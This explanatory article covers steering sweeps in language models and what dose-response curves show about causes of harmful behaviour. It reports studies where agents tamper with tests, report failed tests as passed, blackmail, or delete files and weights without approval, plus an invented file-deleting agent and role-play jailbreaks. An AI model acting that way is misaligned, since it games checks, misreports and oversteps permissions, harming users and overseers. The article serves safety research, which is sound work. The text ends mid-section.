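# Steering sweeps and dose-response tests as evidence for what causes harmful behavior in language models

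## What is a steering sweep?

A steering sweep is an experiment in which a researcher picks a pattern in a language model's internal activity that may cause some behavior, adds it at a series of strengths while the model runs, and counts how often the behavior occurs at each strength. It is also called a dose-response test, after the pharmacology practice of giving several doses of a drug and plotting the effect. The strength is the dose, and the share of answers that show the behavior is the response.

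Safety researchers mostly run sweeps on unwanted behavior such as blackmail or cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B a task whose tests contradict each other, so that no honest solution can pass. Without any intervention, the agent tampered with the tests in 97% of runs. The researchers then subtracted an internal pattern that they interpret as "this task is going badly". At four increasing doses, the cheating rate fell to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%, but at the largest dose the agent also began reporting failed tests as passed. The curve is evidence that the pattern influences cheating. It does not show whether the pattern means what its name suggests, whether it was at work when nobody steered, or whether it explains any particular incident. The answers to all these questions depend on what the researchers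 added or subtracted, where they did so and how they counted cheating.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, transforms that list through a stack of layers, and turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model then picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

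Llama 2-7B-Chat, the 32-layer model in Braun's experiments, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the list stays that length at every layer. Each layer takes the current list as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token.

Information flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot yet tell whether it means a pub or a rod, because the words that distinguish them come later. Steering at one layer and token can therefore affect every layer above it and, through them, every later token.

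### Why a concept might be a direction

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow, which is also described by 4,096 numbers. The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to work on word vectors around 2013, when researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to the layers of a language model. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all concepts are.

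An activation's projection on a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. If the direction has length one, the projection is the dot product of the activation and the direction. For example, if each token's activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, the activation (3, 4) would have a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0) and 4 on the direction (0, 1).

Much of a network's arithmetic is linear, which favors concepts that lie along straight lines. Models also rescale their activations between steps, which may favor storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length. Researchers have repeatedly found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along them changes what the model writes. As counterexamples, Braun cites concepts that lie on curved surfaces and "onion-like" representations, in which the inner and outer shells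 stand for different categories rather than different amounts of one thing. He concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false but that the weak one holds often enough to be useful. A sweep depends on what Braun calls scalability, meaning that moving further along a direction gives more of the concept. This can hold over some range and then level off.

### Three ways to find a direction

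The usual method subtracts averages. A researcher collects N pairs of texts, where one text in each pair shows the behavior and the other does not, records the activations aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ at one layer, and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Subtracting one side's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two sides share and, ideally, leaves only the behavior. Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for their vectors by numerical optimization. Turner and colleagues (2023) found that subtraction was enough, and made a "Love" minus "Hate" vector from a single pair of texts. In the same year, Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering as a general program for reading and controlling such directions. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) then averaged over hundreds of pairs, which gives a less noisy estimate.

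The experimenter must also choose where in the text to read the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reads them at the answer letter for multiple-choice questions. For free-form answers, elicited with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that call for the behavior or its opposite, it compares an average over the whole answer, the answer's last token, and the last token before the answer begins. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses five system prompts of each kind and 20 questions that do not appear in the evaluation. This is a sensible precaution, since the direction might otherwise encode only the subject of the test questions.

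Other teams avoid examples of the behavior. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had models write short narratives in which 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering a corrupted backup, went well or badly. None of the narratives involved cheating. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for 171 emotion words, then subtracted the model's average activation over all emotions from its average for each one. They also removed the main axes of variation in emotionally neutral text, which could contaminate the result.

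The comparison set matters as much as the examples. To find a direction for pain, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared examples of pain with neutral sentences and with sentences about fear, anger and disgust, bad news about the world, and harmless bodily sensations. Subtracting only neutral sentences would have produced a direction that partly represented unpleasantness in general.

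Instead of averaging, one can train a classifier and use its weights as the direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, recorded activations from honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios and fitted a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the answer was honest. The weights give the direction in which that probability rises fastest. In their models, this direction was close to the difference of averages, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

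Unlike averages and classifiers, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name the concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. An encoder computes the features z from the activation x, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = zW + b. Each row of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. A language model usually labels the features afterwards, and the labels can mislead. Tagliabue and colleagues looked at existing features labeled for pain in three models and found that they often encoded something else. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts.

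### The steering formula

With a direction in hand, steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, v is the direction, α is the coefficient, and h′ is what the later layers receive instead of h. A positive α moves the activation towards the concept, and a negative α moves it away. The model's weights don't change.

Choosing a layer can take many runs. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs per behavior. As a shortcut, they ranked layers by how cleanly the two sets of training examples separate along v. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the top three layers recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues chose layer 51 in a similar way, by checking where the direction best sorted held-out stories. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer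 40, so the change can still affect computation in the remaining half of the network.

Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, steered every token, including those in the user's prompt. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered only the agent's own turns. In a test of preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only the words describing some of the options. The choice matters because steering the prompt can change how the model processes its instructions, while steering only the reply leaves that processing intact.

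α means little without its unit. In *Breaking Bad* it is a fraction of the residual stream's norm (the length of the activation vector) at the steered layer. If that norm is 100, then α = −0.25 adds a vector of length 25 pointing away from "going badly". Lu et al. and Sofroniew et al. also scale to the average norm at the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales to each token's own norm, so tokens with longer activation vectors get a bigger push. Herbster et al. instead set α = 1 to the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest answer.

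*ContextEcho* (2026) also uses a measured gap, in this case the difference between the model's activations after a long coding session and at a fresh start. It logged the projection after steering to check that the dose had taken effect. The projection had changed as intended, but the model's behavior did not return to what it was before the session, so a change in projection does not guarantee a change in behavior.

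Measuring α in units tied to the model's own activations also helps a researcher notice when α is large enough to push h′ off-manifold, meaning outside the region of activation space that the model reaches on ordinary inputs.

### Subtracting, removing and setting a value

Subtracting a direction is different from removing it, and reports on steering do not always make the difference clear. Suppose three tokens have projections of 12, 3 and −2 on a direction v of length one. The table shows their projections after each intervention.

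| Intervention | Formula | Projections afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | h | 12, 3, −2 |
| Add, α = 5 | h + 5v | 17, 8, 3 |
| Subtract, α = −5 | h − 5v | 7, −2, −7 |
| Remove | h − (h·v)v | 0, 0, 0 |
| Remove, then restore an average of 2 | h − (h·v)v + 2v | 2, 2, 2 |
| Set to 5 | h + (5 − h·v)v | 5, 5, 5 |
| Hold at or above 0 | h − v·min(h·v, 0) | 12, 3, 0 |

Adding or subtracting shifts every token equally, so it preserves the differences between tokens. Removal (also called ablation) sets every token's projection to zero, which erases those differences and raises tokens with negative projections, such as the one at −2. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant that instead sets the projection to its average over examples without the behavior. This makes sense because a projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral.

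Herbster and colleagues set the projection to a target only on tokens that fall on the dishonest side of their classifier's boundary. Jørgensen and Hansen fix the value of a sparse autoencoder feature, trying settings from 100 to 575. Lu and colleagues set a floor on the projection onto their "Assistant Axis", which tracks how far a model is in its default assistant character. Applying the floor at several adjacent layers cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training by giving it a character) by nearly 60%, with no loss on their capability tests.

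Removal has no dose. It gives a single point on a graph, so a sweep normally varies α, or else the target value.

### From answers to a failure rate

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers sample many responses at each coefficient and report the failure rate, the share that show the harmful behavior. If the behavior leaves detectable evidence, researchers can grade responses with a fixed rule. For example, in the *Breaking Bad* coding tasks, editing or deleting a test counted as cheating.

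Scoring most other behavior requires judgment, and a second language model usually does it. Lu and colleagues checked their judge against a human on 200 answers and found 91.6% agreement. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but not to read much into a gap of two or three points between neighboring doses. Herbster and colleagues had their judge score honesty and coherence separately, which guards against counting garbled text as a success.

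Some teams avoid sampling. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses greedy decoding, so that any difference between outputs comes from α, and includes a run at α = 0 to check for drift in the software. Each prompt then yields only one answer, so the rate is a share of prompts and doesn't show how often the model fails on any one of them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked yes-or-no questions and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. This is precise and takes little compute, but it works only when a single token can express the behavior.

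Agents act over many steps, and the action being studied may come late in a run. Researchers can therefore use resampling, restarting the model many times from a fixed point in a transcript and measuring how often it takes that action.

The unsteered rate limits what a sweep can show. In *Breaking Bad*, the unsteered agent cheated 97% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore used a second task, on which the agent cheated 41% of the time. Adding the direction raised that rate to 75% and then 87%. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of its test scenarios, so the rate could rise or fall. Steering with the "desperate" direction raised it, and steering with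 "calm" lowered it.

### An invented example: the agent that deletes files

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy shared folders and has told it to always ask before deleting anything. In 18% of test runs, the agent deletes files without asking. After reading the transcripts, a researcher suspects that the model's activations represent permission as already granted.

She has the model write several hundred short stories in which someone acts with approval, and the same number in which approval is still pending. None of the stories involve files. Her direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations, scaled to length one. She picks the layer where this direction best separates held-out stories of the two kinds, and adds the direction there at every token of the agent's own turns. She sets the coefficients as fractions of the average activation norm at that layer. At each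 coefficient, she runs the agent 200 times on the same tasks, and a script searches the logs for deletions made without approval.

| Coefficient α | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved deletion | 4% | 9% | 18% | 37% | 61% |

She would then repeat the sweep with a norm-matched control, a random or unrelated vector of the same length added in the same way, to check whether adding any vector of that length makes the agent careless.

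In a similar experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 models buttons described as deleting the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own. Unsteered models chose such buttons in 0 to 5% of trials. Models steered with the pain direction, or fine-tuned, chose them in 51 to 94%, even when the button offered nothing in return. When told to press either a harmful or a harmless button, the steered 32-billion-parameter model pressed the harmful one 94% of the time. Steering with random vectors of the same length produced far fewer harmful choices.

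## Why would a graded response count as evidence of a cause?

In the invented example, the share of runs with an unapproved deletion rose from 4% to 61% as the coefficient increased from −0.2 to +0.2. A reader might draw any of four conclusions from that curve, some much stronger than others.

| Claim | What it asserts | For the file-deleting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changing the projection on this direction changes the failure rate | Adding the vector makes unapproved deletions more frequent |
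| Meaning | The direction represents the concept in its name | The vector stands for "someone has already given permission" |
| Involvement | The direction carried the effect in failures that occurred without steering | In the 18% of unsteered runs that ended in a deletion, this direction helped to produce it |
| Origin | This mechanism is why a particular incident happened | The agent wiped a client's folder last Tuesday because its activations represented permission as given |

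The curve directly tests only the influence claim. The meaning claim could still be false, because the curve would look the same if the researcher's vector represented a general readiness to act and had little to do with permission. The involvement claim could also be false, because the unsteered agent might delete files when it loses track of its instructions in long sessions, while steering causes deletions through a different mechanism. The origin claim needs all the evidence that the involvement claim needs, plus evidence about one particular run.

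A steering test can count against the claim that a direction was involved in ordinary failures. If a researcher moves the projection across the whole range it covers in ordinary runs and the failure rate doesn't change, the direction probably had little to do with those failures. A change in the failure rate is weaker evidence for involvement, because steering along many unrelated directions would change it too.

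### Hill's biological gradient

The best-known argument from dose to cause comes from epidemiology. In *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) set out nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. The fifth was the biological gradient, or dose-response curve, and his example was smoking. Among doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise added "a very great deal" to the fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

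A graded response helps in studies of smoking because nobody assigned people to smoke. Smokers may differ from non-smokers in diet, exercise or many other ways, and one of those differences might be the real cause of their higher death rate. If the death rate rises with each extra packet, any other cause would have to increase with the number of packets too, which rules out many candidates.

A graded response does not rule out every other explanation. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, argue that the gradient is weaker evidence than many people think. In their example, overcrowded housing may lead people to drink more and also expose them to tuberculosis. If both effects grow with the degree of crowding, the data will show a smooth curve linking alcohol to tuberculosis even if alcohol has no effect on the disease. A real cause can also lack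 a visible gradient, as with allergens that have no effect below some threshold.

A steering sweep has no such problem with confounding, because the experimenter sets the dose. She runs the same prompts at every coefficient, so differences between prompts can't explain a link between the coefficient and the failure rate. Hill covered this situation under a separate viewpoint, experiment, which he thought could give the strongest support of all. He also said the practical question was whether changing the suspected cause changes how often an unwanted event occurs. That is almost exactly the influence claim, and two doses, zero and one other, are enough to test it if each has enough runs.

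The extra doses in a sweep therefore provide different evidence from the extra packets of cigarettes in Hill's data. Hill's gradient counted against any rival cause that did not grow with the dose. In steering, every ingredient of the vector grows with the dose. If the "permission" vector is partly about permission and partly about haste, doubling α doubles both parts, and the curve is equally smooth whichever part causes the behavior. Similarly, a randomized drug trial can show that a pill works without showing which ingredient is responsible. The additional doses do show how strongly the model responds, over what range, and whether the response keeps the same form throughout.

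### Why almost any vector produces some slope

The response is easiest to analyze in log-odds. If a behavior has probability p, its log-odds are

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 5% gives about −2.94, and 95% gives about +2.94. Unlike probabilities, which stay between 0 and 100%, log-odds have no limits, so an intervention can keep adding the same amount to them.

For a given prompt, L depends on the activation h at the steered layer. The gradient of L, written g, is a list of numbers as long as h. Each entry gives the rate at which L changes as the corresponding entry of h increases. For a small coefficient,

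L(h + αv) ≈ L(h) + α (v · g)

This is a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change that is proportional to α. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with g = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · g = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and steering with α = 0.5 raises the log-odds by about 0.2.

The slope is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to g. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a vector chosen without regard to the behavior almost never is, so nearly every such vector gives a nonzero slope. About half of them raise the failure rate when added, and the rest raise it when subtracted.

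A nonzero slope can still be tiny. In a space of d dimensions, the dot product of a random vector of length one with g is typically about 1/√d of the largest possible value. Llama 2-7B-Chat has 4,096 dimensions, so the fraction is 1/64. If the best possible direction raised the log-odds by 1.5 per unit, a random one would typically shift them by about 0.02, which would move a 5% failure rate to 5.1%. A researcher would need around 300,000 runs at each dose to detect the difference. But researchers usually steer with directions for things such as fear, urgency or formality, which are likely to overlap with g much more than a random vector does, because so much of what a model writes depends on them. Many of these directions would give a visible curve for blackmail or cheating, whether or not they have any special connection to those behaviors.

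Testing whether the slope differs from zero is therefore too easy to pass. A more informative test compares the slope with that of control vectors and checks over what range of doses it holds. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction for correct answers shifted the outcome by 9.1 percentage points between the two ends of the sweep, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models playing simple strategic games, treats the slope itself as the result, reporting a slope for each family of games, an uncertainty range obtained by resampling the games, and the number of games in which the slope was positive.

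The range matters because the approximation above uses only the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient may change as α grows and the activation moves. The total change is still α times v · g if g is the average gradient along the whole path from h to h + αv. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which traces how refusal vectors act inside a model, uses this kind of average, computing gradients at evenly spaced points between the unsteered and steered activations. If the log-odds rise in a straight line over a wide range of doses, the model's sensitivity to v has hardly changed along the way, whereas a bend in the line means that it has.

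### From a straight line to an S-shaped curve

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time without steering, and each unit of α adds 1.5 to the log-odds. The failure rate at each dose is

p(α) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.94 + 1.5α))

| α | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4.44 | −2.94 | −1.44 | 0.06 | 1.56 | 3.06 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 5% | 19% | 51% | 83% | 96% |

Each unit multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The log-odds rise in equal steps, but the failure rate rises by 14, 32, 31 and then 13 percentage points over the four steps. This traces a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The model's sensitivity to the vector stays constant throughout, and the S shape comes entirely from converting log-odds to percentages.

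The size of an effect in percentage points therefore depends heavily on the baseline rate. The same vector at α = 1 adds 14 points to a 5% baseline, 32 points to a 50% baseline and only 8 points to a 90% baseline. Comparing two directions by the points they add can be misleading if the tests had different baselines, while comparing their slopes in log-odds avoids this. The file-deleting agent's rates of 4%, 9%, 18%, 37% and 61% rise by 0.8 to 1.0 in log-odds at each step, which is close to a straight line, although the percentages look like an accelerating curve.

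### Two theories that predict a sigmoid

Bigelow and colleagues derive the straight line from a theory of what steering does. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing a psychopath". Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, which is the belief that the model starts with before it weighs the evidence. In log-odds, the two effects add:

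log-odds = b + a·α + E(N)

Here b is the starting point, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and E(N) is the evidence from N examples in the prompt. Each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

To test the theory, they gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, followed by a new statement to accept or reject. They used five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They fitted the equation to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at the held-out strengths. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at r = 0.98. The equation also predicted how many examples the model would need to adopt the persona at each steering strength (r = 0.97). The persona's answer was "No" for half of the statements, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not have made the persona's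 answers more likely on average.

These results are good evidence that steering adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. They are weaker evidence about belief, because anything that added a constant to the log-odds would give the same sigmoid and combine with the prompt in the same way, whether or not the vector represented the persona. The linear relationship held only for coefficients between −3 and +3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and +1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Outside these ranges, the model's answers drifted towards chance, 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

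Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze how steering changes the probabilities of individual tokens. They prove their results for a simplified model that turns each context directly into a list of numbers, and then into token probabilities, with no layers in between, and they assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), where M measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept in the steering data, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

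Suppose, for example, that a vocabulary has only three words, "fine" (M = 0), "stern" (M = 1) and "murderous" (M = 2), and that the last two belong to the concept "menace".

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 90% | 71% | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| "stern" | 8% | 17% | 23% | 15% | 7% |
| "murderous" | 2% | 12% | 42% | 76% | 92% |
| Both menacing words | 10% | 29% | 65% | 91% | 99% |

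The probability of the concept as a whole follows a sigmoid. The probability of "stern" rises and then falls, because "murderous" gains faster and eventually takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall like "stern", that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens within it, and that the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The shape of a curve therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts. If an agent moves from veiled hints to open threats as the dose rises, a script that searches for hints will record a peak and a decline, even though blackmail in general becomes steadily more frequent.

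Because real models rescale their activations between steps, a very large steering strength α leaves almost nothing in the activation except the added vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then stops depending on the prompt. They also tested the theory with twelve concepts on eleven models of up to 8 billion parameters. At each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. The curves were "mostly sigmoidal", and cleaner for easy concepts such as joy than for harder ones such as lying. But the judge was instructed to accept a single related word, even in text that made no sense, so the curve could stay high after the output became incoherent.

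### Abstention in Gemma 3 27B

One of the clearest measured dose-response curves is for a harmless behavior, declining to answer a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions.

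They built a direction for confidence by taking the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of 25 questions. In one set, the model had strongly preferred its chosen answer to abstaining, and in the other it had only slightly preferred it. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply encode whether it was right. They scaled the vector to 3% of the residual stream's norm, multiplied it by strengths from 0.5 to 2, and steered both toward and away from confidence on 500 questions they had not used to build it.

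Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% at a steering strength of −2 to 7.0% at +2. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that the log-odds of abstaining fell by 0.82 per unit of strength. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The unsteered rate provides a check on the shape of the curve. In log-odds, abstention rates of 66.5% and 7.0% are 0.69 and −2.59. A straight line between them passes through −0.95 at zero strength, which is an abstention rate of 28%, and the measured rate was 28.2%. A straight line through the percentages would have given 37%. The curve therefore passes through the model's ordinary behavior, with steering raising abstention in one direction and lowering it in the other. Because the largest dose was also only about 6% of the activation's norm, this is strong evidence for the influence claim.

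It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the parts that pass through different intermediate quantities. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. However, they measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The model always picked the most probable option, so it abstained whenever that difference was negative, which makes the measure almost the same as the outcome. They also used this difference to choose the 50 questions for the steering vector, which creates a related problem. A direction representing an inclination to answer would fit these results about as well as one representing confidence.

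Kumaran and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on steering. They measured the models' confidence in a first round with no option to abstain, and it predicted which questions the models declined in a second round. This held for all four models in the main analysis, including GPT-4o. This result supports the idea that confidence matters in unsteered runs, which a sweep alone could not have shown.

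### More willing, or less able to tell the difference?

Psychologists use signal detection theory as a standard way to separate these possibilities. When someone listens for a faint tone, their sensitivity is how well they can tell trials with a tone from trials without one. Their criterion is how much evidence they need before they report a tone. If they lower their criterion, they make more correct reports and more false alarms, even though they hear no better.

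The same distinction applies to the file-deleting agent. Suppose that without steering it deletes files in 60% of tasks where the user has approved the deletion and in 18% of tasks where approval is pending. At α = +0.1, the rate on pending tasks rises to 37%. If the rate on approved tasks stays at 60%, the agent has become worse at telling the two situations apart, which is what we would expect if the vector makes pending approval look like approval. If the rate on approved tasks rises to 80%, the agent distinguishes the two situations as well as before but is more willing to delete. The curve for unapproved deletions is identical in both cases, so distinguishing these cases requires measuring the approved tasks too.

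*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this analysis to models deciding whether to act, for example by calling a tool. It looks for a direction that moves the criterion and tests it at strengths that leave sensitivity roughly unchanged. On every split of the data, steering lowered the criterion and the models called tools more often. A vector like this, which makes a model act more readily in general, could also produce a rising curve for a harmful action. That would be worth knowing, but it would undermine the meaning claim for a direction that researchers had named "malice" or "desperation".

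### An inverted U across 50 behaviors

Many dose-response curves do not rise steadily. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, writing styles, public figures and misaligned behaviors such as deception and manipulation. They steered at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

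The trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Misaligned behaviors and personality traits had lower peak scores than stylistic targets, and their scores began to decline at smaller coefficients. A few formatting habits kept growing stronger as the coefficient rose.

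Different graders probably explain part of the difference between Bas and Novak's curve and the sigmoids of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The judge used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues accepted any related word, however garbled the text, while Bas and Novak's used a detailed rubric for each trait and would be unlikely to score an incoherent string of words highly as manipulation. Both curves could therefore accurately describe similar text. The position of the peak also depends on the vector. When Bas and Novak built a vegan persona vector from more examples, its score kept climbing at coefficients where vectors from smaller sets had already begun to fail. They think the additional data reduced noise in the vector. A peak at α = 5 is therefore specific to one vector, grader and model, not a fixed property of the behavior.

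### Thresholds

When a behavior is rare, a constant slope in log-odds can look like a switch in the model, with nothing happening at low doses and the behavior then appearing suddenly. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs without steering, and each unit of α again adds 1.5 to the log-odds, the rate is 0.4% at α = 1, 2% at α = 2, 8% at α = 3 and 29% at α = 4. With 200 runs at each dose, a researcher would expect roughly 1, 4, 17 and 58 failures. On a graph of percentages, the line looks flat and then rises steeply, although each unit has the same effect on the log-odds. This is common in safety work, where the failures that matter most are often rare.

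Some thresholds may be real. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activations as lying in basins, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. The model corrects small displacements, but a large enough push moves the activation over the rim into another basin. In one experiment, the researchers steered only the first activation of the model's response to "Why is the sky blue?" into the basin for refusals. The model refused, and its later activations stayed in that basin without further steering. If this is right, small doses may do almost nothing because the model corrects them, and the first-order argument above will describe only the tiny effects that remain.

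A basin would also make the effect of a given dose differ from prompt to prompt, since some activations start closer to the edge than others. The basins study chooses a separate steering strength for each input for this reason. If each prompt switches abruptly at its own dose, and these doses are spread out, the failure rate averaged over many prompts rises in a smooth S-curve that hides the switches. The Gemma curve is an example. The model always gave its most probable answer, so at any one layer and strength it either answered or declined each question. The smooth curve describes how the tipping points are distributed over 500 questions and a range of layers. It doesn't show that the model's tendency to abstain on any single question changed gradually. To test that, a researcher would have to look at the probabilities for one question at a time, or resample many answers to it at each dose.

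### Plateaus

A plateau at 50% or 70% needs an explanation, unlike one near 100%, where the rate cannot go higher. The simplest possible explanation is that different prompts tip at different values of α. Suppose half of the prompts tip at α = 1 and the other half at α = 5, with a slope of 3 log-odds per unit. The overall rate will be about 2% at α = 0, 48% at 2, 50% at 3, 52% at 4 and 98% at 6. One direction controls all of the behavior in this example, and the prompts differ only in their log-odds at α = 0. But a researcher who stopped at α = 4 might conclude that the direction controls half of the behavior and that some other mechanism controls the rest. Alternatively, some prompts may never tip, for instance because the agent has no way to carry out the harmful act in those tasks.

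On yes-or-no questions, a plateau at 50% may mean that the model has stopped processing the question, as Bigelow and colleagues saw at extreme steering coefficients.

A flat dose-response curve can also hide a large effect. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, models chose between two actions, each labeled with a letter, and the researchers swapped the labels in half of the trials so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. At a very large dose, steering made the models pick the same letter whichever action it stood for. The average effect on their actions was therefore zero, even though steering had completely overridden their choices.

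### Reversals

Hill wrote that if light smokers had died of lung cancer more often than heavy smokers, the case against smoking would have been weaker, though not necessarily destroyed, and he would have needed a more complicated account of cause and effect. Similarly, if stronger steering toward a concept produced fewer failures than weaker steering, the experiment would still be evidence that the concept influences the behavior, because the experimenter set the dose and the failure rate changed with it. But it would contradict the simple claim that more of the concept produces more of the behavior.

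When a harmful behavior declines under strong steering, the usual alternative explanation is that the steering damaged the model. Models commonly break down at high coefficients, and a model that can no longer write coherent sentences can't write a convincing blackmail letter. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) marks three points on its curves: the dose at which the behavior flips, a "sweet spot", and the dose at which the text collapses. In Qwen2.5 models, strong steering towards an emotion also made the model switch into Chinese, in words that matched the emotion. A grader that looked only for English expressions of fear or anger could have recorded this as a decline.

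Graders can create false peaks as well. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. They read the answers and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted as evil. After they gave the judge examples of gloomy text that should not count, most of the early peak disappeared.

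A reversal can also come from a second process inside the model that responds to the steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and counted how often it corrected itself partway through an answer. Self-correction was rare at every strength, peaking at 2.7% of responses just below the researchers' calibrated threshold strength. They suggest that weaker steering disrupts the answer too little to trigger a correction, while stronger steering leaves the model unable to recover. If such corrections were more common, they could lower the rate of a harmful behavior at middle doses but not at higher ones, producing a dip unrelated to the direction's meaning. Steering also produced a reversal in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model.

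A reversal matters more if it occurs at doses that resemble the model's ordinary variation. If the failure rate rises steadily across that range and falls only at much larger doses, the slope near zero still describes how the model responds in normal use. If the effect changes direction within that range, a single slope isn't useful, and the researcher has to report which doses raise the failure rate and which lower it.

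## How should a sweep be run and analyzed?

The researcher with the file-deleting agent has to choose prompts, a layer, coefficients, a grading rule and a number of runs. If she makes these choices after seeing which ones give a strong effect, her curve will exaggerate the effect. She can avoid this by dividing her prompts into two sets, using the first set to make every choice, writing the choices down, and then running the sweep once on the second.

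### Build the direction on one set of prompts and test it on another

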